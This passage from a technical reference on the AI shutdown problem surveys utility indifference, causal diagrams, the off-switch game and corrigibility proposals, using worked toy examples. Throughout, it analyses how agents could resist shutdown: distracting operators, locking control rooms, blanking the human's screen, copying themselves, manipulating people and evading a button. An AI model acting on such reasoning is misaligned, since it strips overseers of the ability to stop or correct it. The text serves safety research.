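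A third subagent that bets on the shutdown might lead the AI to influence it. Suppose that the AI has agreed to continue when the sign appears, and that the third subagent wins s points if nobody presses the button. Distracting the operator cuts the chance of a press from 0.9 to 0.1, which raises the third subagent's expected winnings by 0.8s points. The first subagent loses 1 point and the second loses nothing. If s is more than 1.25, the third subagent could make up the first's loss and still come out ahead. A designer would have to prevent such transfers, which may be difficult in an AI whose parts work together by trading. The third subagent would have this incentive even if it didn't care about the AI's actions for their own sake, because its winnings depend on them.

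### The lottery

Another commenter disputed the third claim with an example in which somebody has entered the AI in a paperclip lottery. If the AI wins, it gets a great many paperclips and becomes harder to shut down. The commenter argued that both subagents would plan to keep the button unpressed after a win. That would add a case with many paperclips to the first subagent's average, which covers the cases without a press, and remove a bad case from the second's average, which covers the cases with a press.

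The commenter's example has three equally likely scenarios. Somebody presses the button in the first, nobody does in the second, and the AI controls the button in the third. Both subagents score 0 in the first two scenarios. In the third, the first subagent scores 6 and the second scores −6. The first subagent averages its scores over the scenarios without a press, and the second over the scenarios with one. If the AI would press the button in the third scenario, the first subagent's average is 0 and the second's is (0 − 6)/2 = −3. If it would not, the averages rise to (0 + 6)/2 = 3 and 0. Both subagents therefore favor leaving the button unpressed.

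These are conditional averages, as noted in the reply, and the subagents don't use them. An intervention sets the button in all three scenarios, including the one where the AI supposedly controls it. If the scores come from winning the lottery, the first subagent expects (0 + 0 + 6)/3 = 2 and the second expects −2, whatever the AI plans to do with the button. The commenter agreed that the example had assumed ordinary conditioning. The example is another case of managing the news, like the coin and the arm, and the interventions do prevent that.

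### A button that nobody can reach

The same commenter then raised a problem that the interventions make worse. Both subagents have bet all their influence on the button's state and want it read accurately, but neither thinks that people determine that state. To them, people can only interfere with the reading, for example by cutting a wire or standing in front of the camera that watches the button. Both subagents would therefore be happy to lock the button in a vault full of sensors with no humans inside.

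Wentworth and Lorell had already conceded much of this. Their AI doesn't try to keep the button working or the operators alive, and it doesn't particularly care whether its actions happen to kill them. A further exchange confirmed that the second subagent wouldn't veto removing the button, since it expects the button to be pressed regardless. They hope only that the first subagent won't bother to remove it. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) define a more demanding property, shutdown instructability. They show that it implies appropriate shutdown behavior, and also that humans keep their autonomy and the agent avoids harming its user.

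Where the designer places the intervention in the shutdown channel also matters. One commenter expected the AI to copy itself to other systems indefinitely, because each subagent expects to control the copies. The reply called this desirable, provided that the copies also obey the button, and argued that the subagents would only make the signal from the button more accurate. But if the designer applies the intervention to the signal instead of the button, both subagents assume that the signal will arrive whatever happens to the equipment that transmits it. The commenter pointed out that they would then have no reason to copy that equipment, so the copies would never receive the signal when someone pressed the button.

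### Vetoed investments and the choice of default

Thornley, whose own proposal had started Wentworth and Lorell thinking about subagents, asked whether the vetoes would block long-term investment. In his example, if there is no shutdown, the default yields a utility of 0 at every step, while investing yields −1 at the first step and 10 at every later step. If the true chance of an early shutdown is small, people will want the AI to invest. But the second subagent is certain that shutdown comes at step 2, so it compares −1 followed by shutdown with 0 followed by shutdown and vetoes the investment.

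The answer was that the two subagents have different utility functions, so an action that lowers the first's utility by a point now may leave the second's unchanged or even raise it. This is correct, but it makes the AI's usefulness depend on the details of U_S. A function that rewards halting with little further impact may well penalize a half-built factory. The first subagent also can't compensate the second with a share of the later profits, because the second expects to be in control by then. Thornley also worried that it might be hard to keep the subagents so mistaken about the chance of shutdown, and that the mistake might spread to their other beliefs. This was accepted as a drawback in the reply.

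The default action raises a similar difficulty. Doing nothing is the obvious choice, but if doing nothing also scores highest under U_S, the second subagent will veto all work. In the running example, a default worth 0 to the second subagent would hold f at zero, and one worth −20 would let the AI continue in every shift. The designer has to find a default that scores low enough under U_S for the second subagent to allow work, but that isn't dangerous when the AI takes it. One commenter thought finding such a default was almost certainly as hard as the original problem.

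Even with a suitable default, the subagents have to agree on how often the AI continues. Wentworth and Lorell would give most of the bargaining power to the first subagent, so that people can see what the AI does when it mostly pursues U_N. A commenter didn't see how a designer could do this when both subagents hold a full veto, since either can threaten to block everything until it gets a larger share. In the example, the second subagent could insist on winding down in every shift. The first might give in, because it would then get 6 instead of 7, which is more than the 4 it gets from the default. The commenter suggested giving the subagents beliefs about each other that make such threats unattractive, but warned that these beliefs might mislead the AI when it deals with similar-looking programs in the outside world.

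The first subagent could also try to escape the veto. Without the veto, the AI would continue in every shift and the first subagent would get 10. Another commenter expected the subagents to try to murder each other before the button is pressed, and doubted that the balance would hold if one became much smarter than the other. Wentworth and Lorell assume that both subagents will stick to negotiating, and list how to make them do so as an unsolved problem.

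## Causal diagrams: an incentive to respond and an incentive to control

Whether an agent has a reason to use a warning and whether it has a reason to tamper with one both depend on what causes what. A causal influence diagram shows these causal relationships as arrows between nodes, and a designer can often answer both questions from the arrows, without any numbers. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) proves that the tests for doing so are correct.

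### The shutdown channel as a diagram

A diagram has three kinds of node. A decision node is a choice the agent makes, a utility node is a quantity it tries to maximize, and a chance node is anything else that can vary. An arrow means that one node directly affects another, and the arrows never form a loop. If an arrow runs from a variable to a decision node, the agent sees that variable before it chooses.

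The shutdown channel in the running example is a chain:

sign → human decision → press → outcome

The sign is the operator's walk, and the human decision is whether the operator goes through with the press on reaching the button. Both are chance nodes, like the press, because only the agent's own choices count as decisions. The outcome is the utility node. The agent's action is a decision node with three arrows of its own:

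- sign → action, because the agent sees the walk
- action → outcome, because work earns points and a halt in mid-task loses them
- action → human decision, because the agent can distract the operator

### Three tests

A variable has *value of information* if the agent could score higher by seeing it before choosing. The test is to draw an arrow from the variable to the action and ask whether the variable still gives information about the outcome once the agent knows its action and everything else it observes. Information can pass along arrows in either direction, but knowing a variable in the middle of a chain blocks it, as does knowing a common cause. Where two arrows point to the same variable, information passes between their sources only if the agent knows that variable or one of its effects.

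The walk passes this test because it is linked to the press through a human decision that the agent can't see. The diagram can also include the operator's alarm, which causes both a worried face and the walk. The face then has value of information for an agent that can't see the corridor, but if alarm leads to a press only through the walk, the face has none for an agent that already sees the walk.

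A variable has a *response incentive* if, under every optimal policy, some intervention on the variable would change what the agent does. The test is to delete the arrows from useless observations and then look for a chain of arrows from the variable to the action. The operator's alarm may have a response incentive even if the agent doesn't see it, because alarm causes the walk and the agent sees the walk. Everitt and colleagues remark that a response incentive on a shutdown button may be desirable, so that the system shuts down when asked.

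An agent has an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable X if its action can change its utility by changing X. Let U be the agent's utility, and let U(X_d) be the utility it would get if X took the value it would have had under some other action d, while everything else followed from the agent's actual action. Formally, the incentive exists if there is some d for which, under every optimal policy, the expected value of U(X_d) differs from that of U. In the diagram, the test is whether a chain of arrows runs from the action through X to the outcome.

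*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difference with a lecturer who wants students to do well on a test and is deciding whether to put a lecture online. The lecturer has a control incentive on attendance, because the decision affects attendance and attendance affects the results. The number of graduate students in the class also affects attendance. The lecturer knows this number but can't change it, so it has a response incentive but no control incentive. Student illness has neither, because the lecturer can't know about it in advance.

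Designers want the agent to treat the sign as the lecturer treats the number of graduate students. In the running example it does, because the walk has already begun when the agent chooses its action, and no arrow leads from the action to the walk. But a chain runs from the action through the human decision and the press to the outcome, so the agent may have a control incentive on both the decision and the press. With the plain switch between utilities, it does have one, and after the sign it distracts the operator and expects 6.1 points. If a press remained as likely as it would have been had the agent continued, distraction would be worth −17.1 points.

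If the agent can also decide before the shift whether to lock the control room, a chain runs from that earlier decision through the sign to the outcome. The agent may then have a control incentive on the sign before the shift, though it has none once the walk has started. The tests cover one decision at a time, so a designer has to repeat them for each decision and specify the policy the agent expects to follow afterwards.

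The diagram rules out an incentive if the required chain of arrows is missing, whatever numbers are attached to it. Finding a chain shows only that some set of numbers would create the incentive, and the diagram doesn't show how strong it would be. The designer also has to know where the arrows go, which is hard when one of the nodes is a human decision.

### Which arrow to cut

The agent we want has a response incentive on the sign but no control incentive on the sign or the press. Its diagram is the one above without the arrow from the action to the human decision or any arrow from an earlier decision to the sign. In reality the agent can distract operators and lock doors, so a designer can remove these arrows only from the model the agent uses to plan.

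The Taylor and Olah rule removes every arrow into the press, so its agent loses the control incentive and also the response incentive on the walk.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, cut fewer arrows. They call part of the world delicate if it is hard to specify a reward for and vulnerable to deliberate manipulation. A user's political beliefs are one example, and a human's decision about shutdown fits the description too. Their agent compares each action a with a default action ā, and it counts the effects of a only along permitted paths. The delicate variables, Z, keep the values they would have had under ā. The agent therefore maximizes

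U(a, Z_ā),

in which nothing it does can alter Z. It has no control incentive on Z, but Z still affects the outcome and the agent can still learn about it.

The experimenters demonstrate this with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The short way is worth 10 points and the long way 1, but a person is blocking the short way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. The path-specific agent evaluates every plan as if the person stayed put, so it takes the long way. When the experimenters made it act at random a tenth of the time, it sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then took the short way. It responds to changes in the person's position without causing them on purpose.

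In the running example, suppose the walk, the human decision and the press are delicate, and the default is to keep working. After the sign, the default leads to a press with probability 0.9, so the agent gives the three actions the same scores as Armstrong's updating rule does, and it winds down.

Before the shift, Armstrong's agent would give up points to lock the control room so that it could not react to the walk, but the path-specific agent would give up none. The path-specific agent evaluates the whole default shift, in which most presses follow a walk, and values it at 8.76 whether or not it locks the door. If its camera is not among the delicate variables, it would give up as much as 1.76 points to keep the camera running.

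This result depends on how the designer fills in the delicate variables. Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating a trusted default policy, using a rule for how the variables normally change, or freezing them at their current values. Freezing would make the agent ignore the warning, because the button is still unpressed while the operator is walking. An agent that froze the button in that state would value continuing at 10 and keep working. Simulation preserves the warning but requires a good causal model. Beyond a single time step, experiments alone can't in general identify the effects the agent is supposed to count.

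The agent also disregards presses that it will provoke itself. Suppose that, in a shift without the sign, it discovers a faster method worth 12 points, but using it would alarm the operator and raise the chance of a press to 0.9. The agent calculates with the default chance of 1/90 instead, so it values the method at about 11.6 points and adopts it. At the actual chance of 0.9, the method would be worth −16.8 points if the press came without warning.

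Even without a control incentive, an agent can influence a delicate variable as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues therefore also assume stability, meaning that actions not aimed at the variable are unlikely to harm it. They tested their method on a simulated content recommender, treating users' preferences as delicate. The preferences drifted less than with ordinary training, without a meaningful loss of accuracy. But they still drifted, even when the recommendations were random, because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw. In their post *Counterfactual control incentives*, Gorman and Stuart Armstrong raised a related problem, that an agent may systematically influence a variable statistically linked to its utility without any incentive to do so. In the running example, the path-specific agent has no motive to keep the operator out of the control room, but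 it would lock the door to save a little on heating.

### Obedience, vigilance and caution

An agent could have no incentive to influence its operators and still leave them unable to stop it in time. Carey and Everitt therefore define shutdown instructability by what happens rather than by what the agent is trying to do. Their model has the agent make a first decision, after which the human either requests shutdown (H = 0) or doesn't (H = 1). The agent then makes a second decision, and the system either shuts down (S = 0) or keeps running. U is the human's own utility. A policy is shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

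- Obedience: P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. The agent and any subagents shut down on request, even in situations where the human would not actually have made one.
- Vigilance: the human requests shutdown whenever, given what the human can see, E[U] is lower than E[U with S = 0]. The agent must ensure that this holds with probability 1.
- Caution: E[U with S = 0] ≥ 0, where zero is a neutral level of utility. Without this condition, the agent could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable, so that a vigilant human would have no reason to stop it.

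Together, vigilance, obedience and caution guarantee that the human's expected utility is at least zero. Whenever shutting down would be better than continuing, a vigilant human requests it and an obedient agent complies. In every other case, continuing is at least as good as shutting down. The policy therefore does at least as well as always shutting down, which has an expected utility of at least zero if the agent is cautious.

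A vigilant human may request shutdown more often than necessary, so the definition leaves the agent free to encourage requests. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) also drops the usual ban on causing a shutdown request, because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe perhaps ought to encourage people to stop it. It keeps the ban on preventing a request in specified circumstances. Shutdown instructability also permits some manipulation. In Carey and Everitt's example, an agent cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. A vigilant human need not stop it as long as the overall effect is good.

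If the payoffs in the running example are also the human's utility, the wanted policy fails the caution condition. The condition is based on the average payoff if shutdown happened in every shift, including the nine out of ten in which the agent is in the middle of its work. That average would be −18 for the wanted policy, while always winding down passes with an average of 0. The wanted policy benefits the human by 8.76 points a shift and always winding down by only 5.4, but only the latter meets the definition, because the definition doesn't factor in how rarely shutdown happens without a warning.

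### Causal indifference and what its proof assumes

The algorithm that Carey and Everitt call causal indifference is a version of the Taylor and Olah rule with fixed, equal weights. It chooses the policy π that maximizes

E[R_N | do(H = 1), π] + E[R_S | do(H = 0), π],

where R_N is the normal reward and R_S the shutdown reward. With the payoffs in the running example, the sums are:

| Action | No request | Request | Sum |
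|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 10 | −20 | −10 |
| Wind down | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Distract the operator | 9 | −20 | −11 |

The agent leaves the operator alone, but it winds down in every shift, regardless of the sign. The Taylor and Olah agent, which always continued, also ignored the walk. The two behave differently only because their weights differ.

Proposition 17 in their paper states when causal indifference produces a shutdown instructable policy. It uses a simple shutdown reward, which is −k if the system fails to shut down and 0 if it succeeds. There are two conditions:

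1. For every k above some level, the policies that maximize the sum ensure vigilance and are cautious.
2. At least one obedient policy exists.

For a large enough k, the algorithm then returns a shutdown instructable policy. Let η be the largest absolute value the expected normal reward can have, and suppose that a disobedient policy fails to shut down with probability q after do(H = 0). Its score is at most η − kq. An obedient policy incurs no penalty, so its score is at least −η. If k is greater than 2η/q, the obedient policy scores higher. The model has finitely many policies, so a single k can be large enough for all of them.

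The proof establishes obedience but assumes vigilance and caution. Carey and Everitt call vigilance a bridging assumption because it connects the agent's indifference about the request to the human making the right request. The obedience result is useful because it covers subagents. The equivalent result for utility indifference has to assume that the agent's first action leaves obedience possible. The result for causal indifference assumes only that *some* first action does, and the penalty gives the agent a reason to choose it. A causally indifferent agent would therefore spend resources on machinery that stops on command.

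Carey and Everitt also give an example in which the bridging assumption fails. A human is equally likely to want shutdown or not, and an AI can manipulate the human into sometimes failing to ask for it. Manipulation increases the AI's normal reward by some amount, however small. A causally indifferent AI therefore manipulates the human, because the extra reward doesn't depend on the request. It then obeys whatever request it receives. The human's expected utility is −1/4, whereas shutting the AI down would have given 0.

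The running example violates the assumption too. The shutdown reward in the proposition depends only on whether the agent halts, and the agent halts after a press whichever action it took. All three actions therefore earn a shutdown reward of 0, and the agent continues because continuing has the highest normal reward. Continuing is not cautious, so the proposition doesn't apply. The agent winds down only if R_S penalizes a bad halt, as the payoffs in the table do.

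Carey and Everitt propose another algorithm that maximizes reward subject to the three conditions as hard constraints. If any policy meets them, the one the algorithm returns is shutdown instructable by definition. But vigilance and caution both refer to the human's true utility function, and a designer who had that function could tell the agent to maximize it. Carey and Everitt suggest approximations, such as training the agent to explain the consequences of its plans, or favoring actions with small or reversible effects.

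### An agent that cannot touch the button

In the post *Corrigibility as Constrained Optimisation* (2019), Carey and a co-author suppose that the agent cannot affect the button, even indirectly. Three requirements remain: the agent must have an incentive to shut down after the button is pressed, still be able to shut down, and otherwise pursue its normal goal.

In the running example, this supposition removes distraction and the lock, so an ordinary maximizer with the plain switch follows the wanted policy. The causally indifferent agent still winds down in every shift, which is a drawback of a protection that is no longer needed.

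The ordinary maximizer's good behavior depends on U_N being roughly right. If an error made U_N assign more than 186 points to continuing, instead of 10, the agent would keep working after the sign even with a 0.9 chance of a press. Causal indifference is more fragile, because its agent stops winding down as soon as U_N assigns more than 26 points to continuing. The post makes the same point about any weighted sum, since a large enough error in U_N can outweigh whatever weight the designer gives to shutdown.

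*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives a broader result for environments in which the agent can switch itself off and receive zero reward from then on, or rewire its reward to a constant more than twice the original maximum. No single reward function, added up over time with later rewards discounted, can meet all five criteria from Soares and colleagues across these environments.

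Carey's post proposes a constraint as the remedy. The agent discards every action whose expected shutdown utility, assuming the button is pressed, falls below a threshold, then picks the remaining action that is best under U_N. In the running example, any threshold between −20 and 0 leaves only winding down, however high U_N is for continuing. If preparing for shutdown always conflicts with working, the agent will always favor preparation, so the constraint suits a goal like halting, which needs only limited preparation. An agent that had to prepare for a new production goal might devote everything to preparing.

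The post's alternative is to bound U_N. If U_N always lies between 0 and 1 and failing to halt carries a penalty of 100, an agent that weights the two equally will accept at most one extra percentage point of risk that it can't be stopped.

Neither remedy uses the sign, because both assume a press, however likely one is. If the agent can't affect the button, a designer could instead limit the real probability of a halt in mid-task to, say, 5%. Without the sign, the risk of continuing is 1/90, so the agent may continue. With the sign, the risk is 0.9, so the agent has to wind down, regardless of any error in U_N. But if the agent can again distract the operator, it can also meet the limit by doing so enough to bring the chance of a press below 5%. This earns 9 points and winding down earns 6, so the agent distracts the operator.

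## Treating the human's alarm as information: the off-switch game

Most of the agents so far are certain of U_N, so they don't treat an operator's alarm as evidence that their goal is wrong. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies an agent that tries to do what a human wants without knowing exactly what that is. This agent treats a press of the button, or a hand moving towards it, as evidence that its plan is bad.

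### Why deferring pays

The game concerns a single plan, whose value to the human is U. The human knows U, but the agent has only a probability distribution over it. The agent has three options:

- Act at once and bypass the off switch, which is worth U.
- Propose the plan and wait. The human either lets it go ahead, which is worth U, or switches the agent off, which is worth 0.
- Switch itself off, which is worth 0.

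A rational human lets the plan go ahead when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Waiting is therefore worth E[max(U, 0)]. If the agent decides for itself, the best it can do is act when E[U] is positive and switch itself off when it is negative, which is worth max(E[U], 0). In every possible case, max(U, 0) is at least U and at least 0, so its average is at least E[U] and at least 0. This gives

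E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0),

and the agent never loses by waiting. It strictly gains if it thinks that U could be positive and could be negative.

Suppose the plan is worth 10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2 (these numbers, like those in the running example, were made up for this reference). Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. Waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, because the human stops the plan whenever it is bad. The agent would therefore give up as much as 4 points to keep its off switch working. If it were 99% sure the plan was good, it would still give up as much as 0.2 points.

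The result depends on a link between the press and U. If the human let the plan go ahead with the same probability p whatever the value of U, waiting would be worth p × E[U], which lies between 0 and E[U] and so never beats the better of the two. The press would then carry no more information about U than lightning striking the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this case to the indifference results in *Corrigibility*.

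### A hand on its way to the button

The game has no precursors, so this reference again adds its own extension. The agent is already carrying out the plan. The human reaches for the button 90% of the time when the plan is bad, and either 10% or 60% of the time when it is good. A human who reaches for the button will press it unless the agent stops first or interferes. An orderly stop is worth 0 and an interruption slightly less.

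| | Human reaches in 10% of good cases | Human reaches in 60% of good cases |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the human reaches | 0.26 | 0.66 |
| Chance that the plan is bad, given a reach | 0.69 | 0.27 |
| Value of going on after a reach | −10.8 | 1.8 |
| Value beforehand, if a reach always ends the plan | 6.8 | 2.8 |
| Value beforehand, if the human can't intervene | 4 | 4 |

With the more reliable human, the agent stops before anyone touches the button, because it no longer thinks the plan is good. It has no reason to lock the control room beforehand, since that would lower the plan's value from 6.8 to 4. A camera showing the human's hand would be worth only a little to the agent. Without one, the human would still stop a bad plan, and the agent would lose only the small difference in value between an interruption and an orderly stop. The agent also gains nothing by provoking the human to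 reach for the button, because it would learn nothing about the plan from a reach it had provoked.

When the less reliable human reaches for the button, the agent's estimate still falls, from 4 to 1.8. But the estimate stays above zero, so the agent prefers to keep the human away from the button and go on. Before the human reaches, the agent would give up as much as 1.2 points to lock the room. The agent switches from stopping to resisting when the human reaches for the button in more than 45% of good cases.

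The agent's choice depends on how reliable it *believes* the human to be, so it would also lock out an excellent judge whom it wrongly considered nervous. But nervously reaching for the button does no harm if the agent trusts the human's final decision. Suppose the less reliable human always reconsiders before pressing, and then decides correctly. After a reach, letting the human decide is worth 0.73 × 10 = 7.3, far more than 1.8, so the agent leaves the button alone.

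### Fallible humans and confident agents

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car knows what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so offering the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

They also work out how much fallibility an agent will tolerate. Their human lets the plan go ahead with probability

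π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)),

so mistakes are common when little is at stake and rare when a lot is. A larger β means a less rational human. If the agent's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting over deciding for itself is

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(C).

Here π′ measures how quickly the chance of approval rises with U, and C is the event that the human overrules the agent's best guess. The first term is large when the agent is uncertain and the human's choice depends strongly on U. The second term is what the agent would lose if the human overruled it at random. If the agent has no uncertainty, only the second term remains, so the agent has reason to wait only for a human who never makes a mistake.

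A designer could make the agent more willing to wait by making it more uncertain than the evidence warrants. But in the calculations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the agent was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops the assumption of a normal distribution and the particular model of human error. It shows that for any beliefs and any pattern of irrationality, the agent's choice depends on only five statistics. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, object that this analysis treats an irrational human as someone who minimizes their own utility. They instead model the human as rational within cognitive limits, and prove that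 the agent stays under such a human's supervision only if it explicitly models its uncertainty about what the human wants.

Benavoli and colleagues also describe how people can look less reliable than they are. Developers often train language models on human choices between two answers, and the person has to choose even when the answers are incomparable. The same person may then choose differently on different days, which an agent will interpret as irrationality. In the extended example, an agent that trusts the human's judgment less is more likely to resist shutdown.

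### When the agent's model is wrong

So far the agent's beliefs about U have been correct, given its evidence. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines what happens when a programmer has made a mistake. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game, an agent infers what a human wants from what the human does.

In Carey's game, the human knows a number θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ, so either 2 or −50, and a safe one is worth 1. In one game out of ten, a sign error makes the agent calculate 2 + 52θ instead, so it values the risky action at 2 or 54. Both are more than the safe action's 1, so the agent takes the risky action whatever it learns about θ. The human then loses 50 points in 5% of all games, and no human strategy gives a positive expected payoff.

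Adding a shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty agent sees no reason to obey it. Carey tries several repairs:

- The programmer hard-codes obedience to the command. The human can now ask for the safe action and order a shutdown if the agent does something else, which is worth 0.9 on average. But if the agent can take a route that avoids the state where the command works, the faulty agent takes it.
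- The agent gets a large reward for shutting down. It then shuts down even when it is working properly, and the human gets nothing.
- The agent gets a simple form of utility indifference. It accepts shutdown if the detour costs it a little and avoids shutdown if the detour earns it a little, for example because it can reuse the parts of the button.

An agent that knows it will obey a command avoids situations in which people could give one. This detour interferes with a precursor to the command.

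An error in the prior (the agent's initial probabilities) can have the same effect in the extended example. Suppose the agent initially puts the chance that the plan is bad at 2%, when the true chance is 20%. After the *reliable* human reaches for the button, the agent still values continuing at 5.3. It resists whenever its initial estimate is below about 5%. A sign error is worse, because the human's alarm then makes the agent value continuing more. If the agent counts the bad outcome as +20, and knows from experience how often people reach in each kind of case, a reach raises its estimate from 12 to 16.9.

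Carey argues that a shutdown button exists for cases where every other safeguard has failed, so it shouldn't depend on an error-free prior and reward function. It would be better if the agent obeyed as long as one small, verified module worked. His examples show that hard-coding obedience isn't enough, because the rest of the agent can plan around the module.

### Fully updated deference

Even a correct agent may have better ways to learn than letting people switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that in their game, the human's decision is the only source of information about U. If there were other sources, the agent might disable its off switch, learn about U from them, and then decide.

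Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* develops this into an objection to the whole approach. Designers hope the agent will accept shutdown because it believes people know something about its true goal that it doesn't. But the agent can usually do better by observing people until it knows this too, and then pursuing the goal itself.

In the extended example, an agent that sees the reliable human reach for the button assigns a value of −10.8 to going on and 0 to stopping. If it could hold the human off, pause the plan, and question the human until it knew whether the plan was good, it would resume in the 31% of cases where it was. This option is worth 3.1 points before subtracting any losses from investigating. So the warning leads to a voluntary stop only if the agent has no easy way to investigate while keeping control.

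*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the objection with an AI that considers it equally likely that humans want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. When it starts making blue paperclips, its programmer shouts and lunges for the off switch. The AI can now rule out blue, but has only an even chance of guessing right between the other two. It might therefore do better to let people switch it off, since they would then pursue their own goals, which would partly serve its goal. But it could also refuse, find out which color people like, and fill the universe with red paperclips.

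In an exchange included in the essay, Stuart Russell, a co-author of *The Off-Switch Game*, replied to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-author of *Corrigibility*, that the AI in this story gives zero probability to everything people really want, which no prior should do. He also argued that "keep observing" is an action people might object to, and that unless it is guaranteed to be harmless, their objection is informative and the original theorem applies. He thought that if the AI's final goal were only 0.1% off, people would probably still be much better off than through their own efforts.

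Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops investigating when it expects no further evidence to be worth the effort of gathering it, which can happen long before it is certain. It can foresee that point and defend itself in advance. He expected any learning rule people know how to write down to settle on a goal far from human values. Even an AI produced by a perfect rule wouldn't let anyone switch it off, although nobody would need to.

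The essay traces the disagreement to whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human wishes that no evidence can correct. If it could, the argument from uncertainty fails in exactly the cases for which people want an off switch. Some defenders of the approach think a well-informed agent should defer less, since a drunk or a small child shouldn't be able to switch it off. But then the human's control depends on the agent's own judgment of how well informed it is, and an agent that thinks it has finished learning will treat an attempt to switch it off as a human mistake.

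### When the agent sees more than the human

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) keeps the rational human and the shared goal but gives each side private information. In its main example, an agent helps a human delete some files. The human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the agent knows whether the code it has obtained is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

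| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the agent always waits, the human does best to allow the code on version 2.0 and stop it on version 1.0, for an average of 1. Under the best pair of policies, which averages 1.75, the agent runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. The human can then infer from being asked that the code is modern, and stops it only on version 1.0. Both are better off, even though the agent bypasses a perfectly rational human in half of all cases.

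Garber and colleagues prove that the agent can always defer if the human knows everything the agent knows, and never needs to defer if it knows everything the human knows. Between these extremes, giving the human more information doesn't reliably make the agent defer more. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the agent always defers when the human sees only the first digit of the version number. When the human sees the full number, the agent defers on one type of code and runs the other without asking. Giving the agent less information can also make it defer less. Letting the agent send one more kind of message can change it from always deferring to almost never deferring.

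The agent might also gain by controlling what the human sees, since the human's decision depends on it. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) defines an interfering action as one that gives the human a less informative observation than another available action would. If both sides play optimally, more information never lowers the payoff they can achieve together, so the agent gains nothing by withholding it. Garber and colleagues also consider a human who draws no inference from the agent's decision to wait. More information can lead this human to choices that are worse for both, so the agent could have an incentive to provide less.

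The extended example gives the agent the same motive. With the human who reaches for the off switch in 60% of good cases, the plan's expected value is 2.8 points. It would be 4 if the human saw nothing of the work and never reached for the switch, so the agent would give up as much as 1.2 points to blank the human's screen, the same amount it would give up to lock the room. With the reliable human, a blank screen would lower the plan's expected value by 2.8 points, so the agent would keep the screen on. A clearer display that cut the needless reaches from 60% to 10% would raise the expected value by 4 points, so the agent might also try to make the human a better judge.

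### Ranking deference above the task

All these incentives to defer depend on what the agent believes about the human. Benavoli and colleagues propose to remove this dependence by giving a shutdown instruction lexical priority, so no amount of success at the task can make up for disobeying it. The agent has to prefer stopping if the human says stop and continuing if the human says continue.

Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, a 2026 workshop paper, works out a ranking of this kind for the game of Garber and colleagues. The agent has five utilities:

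| Rank | Utility | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deference | +1 for proposing an action and waiting, −1 for acting without approval, −1 for switching itself off |
| 2 | Access to the switch | Minus any change in the expected chance that the switch works, compared with doing nothing |
| 3 | Truthfulness | +1 if everything the agent tells the human is true, otherwise −1 |
| 4 | Low impact | Minus the average change in a set of other measures, compared with doing nothing |
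| 5 | Task | The ordinary payoff, between −B and B |

The agent maximizes a weighted sum of the five, with weights α₁ > α₂ > α₃ > α₄ > α₅ > 0. The weights must also satisfy

- α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅,
- α₃ > α₄/2 + Bα₅,
- α₄ > 2Bα₅/c,

where c is, in effect, the smallest impact penalty above zero. By waiting instead of acting, the agent gains 2α₁. Its losses on truthfulness, impact and the task can't exceed 2α₃ + α₄ + 2Bα₅, which is less than 2α₁ by the first condition. If task payoffs run from −20 to 20 and c is 0.1, low impact needs more than 400 times the weight of the task.

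In Theorem 1, Nayebi proves that in a single round, every optimal policy waits for approval, leaves the switch working, tells the truth, incurs no impact penalty and, within these limits, does the task as well as possible. This holds regardless of what the agent and the human know or how irrational the human is, because the agent's utility function rewards waiting in itself. To guarantee that the human also benefits, Nayebi has to assume vigilance and caution, two of the conditions for shutdown instructability.

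Theorem 2 allows for errors in the learned utilities and in the agent's planning, and its bound on the chance of a violation grows in proportion to those errors. Theorem 3 extends this to many rounds and to successors, which inherit the same five utilities by construction. Its conditions are very restrictive, since each safety margin has to exceed 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where M is the largest possible total score in a round and γ is the weight of the next round relative to the present one. The margin for low impact is less than α₄, and M is more than 4α₄, so γ has to be below 1/9. The bound also grows quickly with the number of rounds. With γ = 0.1 and ten rounds, it contains a factor of about 1.1 billion, so it is informative only if the errors are tiny.

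This agent reacts to a precursor differently from the agent in the off-switch game. Switching itself off scores −1 on deference, the same as acting without approval, so it won't shut down unasked even if seeing the human reach for the button has lowered the value of its plan to −10.8. It may propose to wind down instead, since a bad plan lowers its expected task payoff, but it must then wait for the human's consent. The agent that valued continuing at 1.8 also waits, and no longer stops the human from reaching the button.

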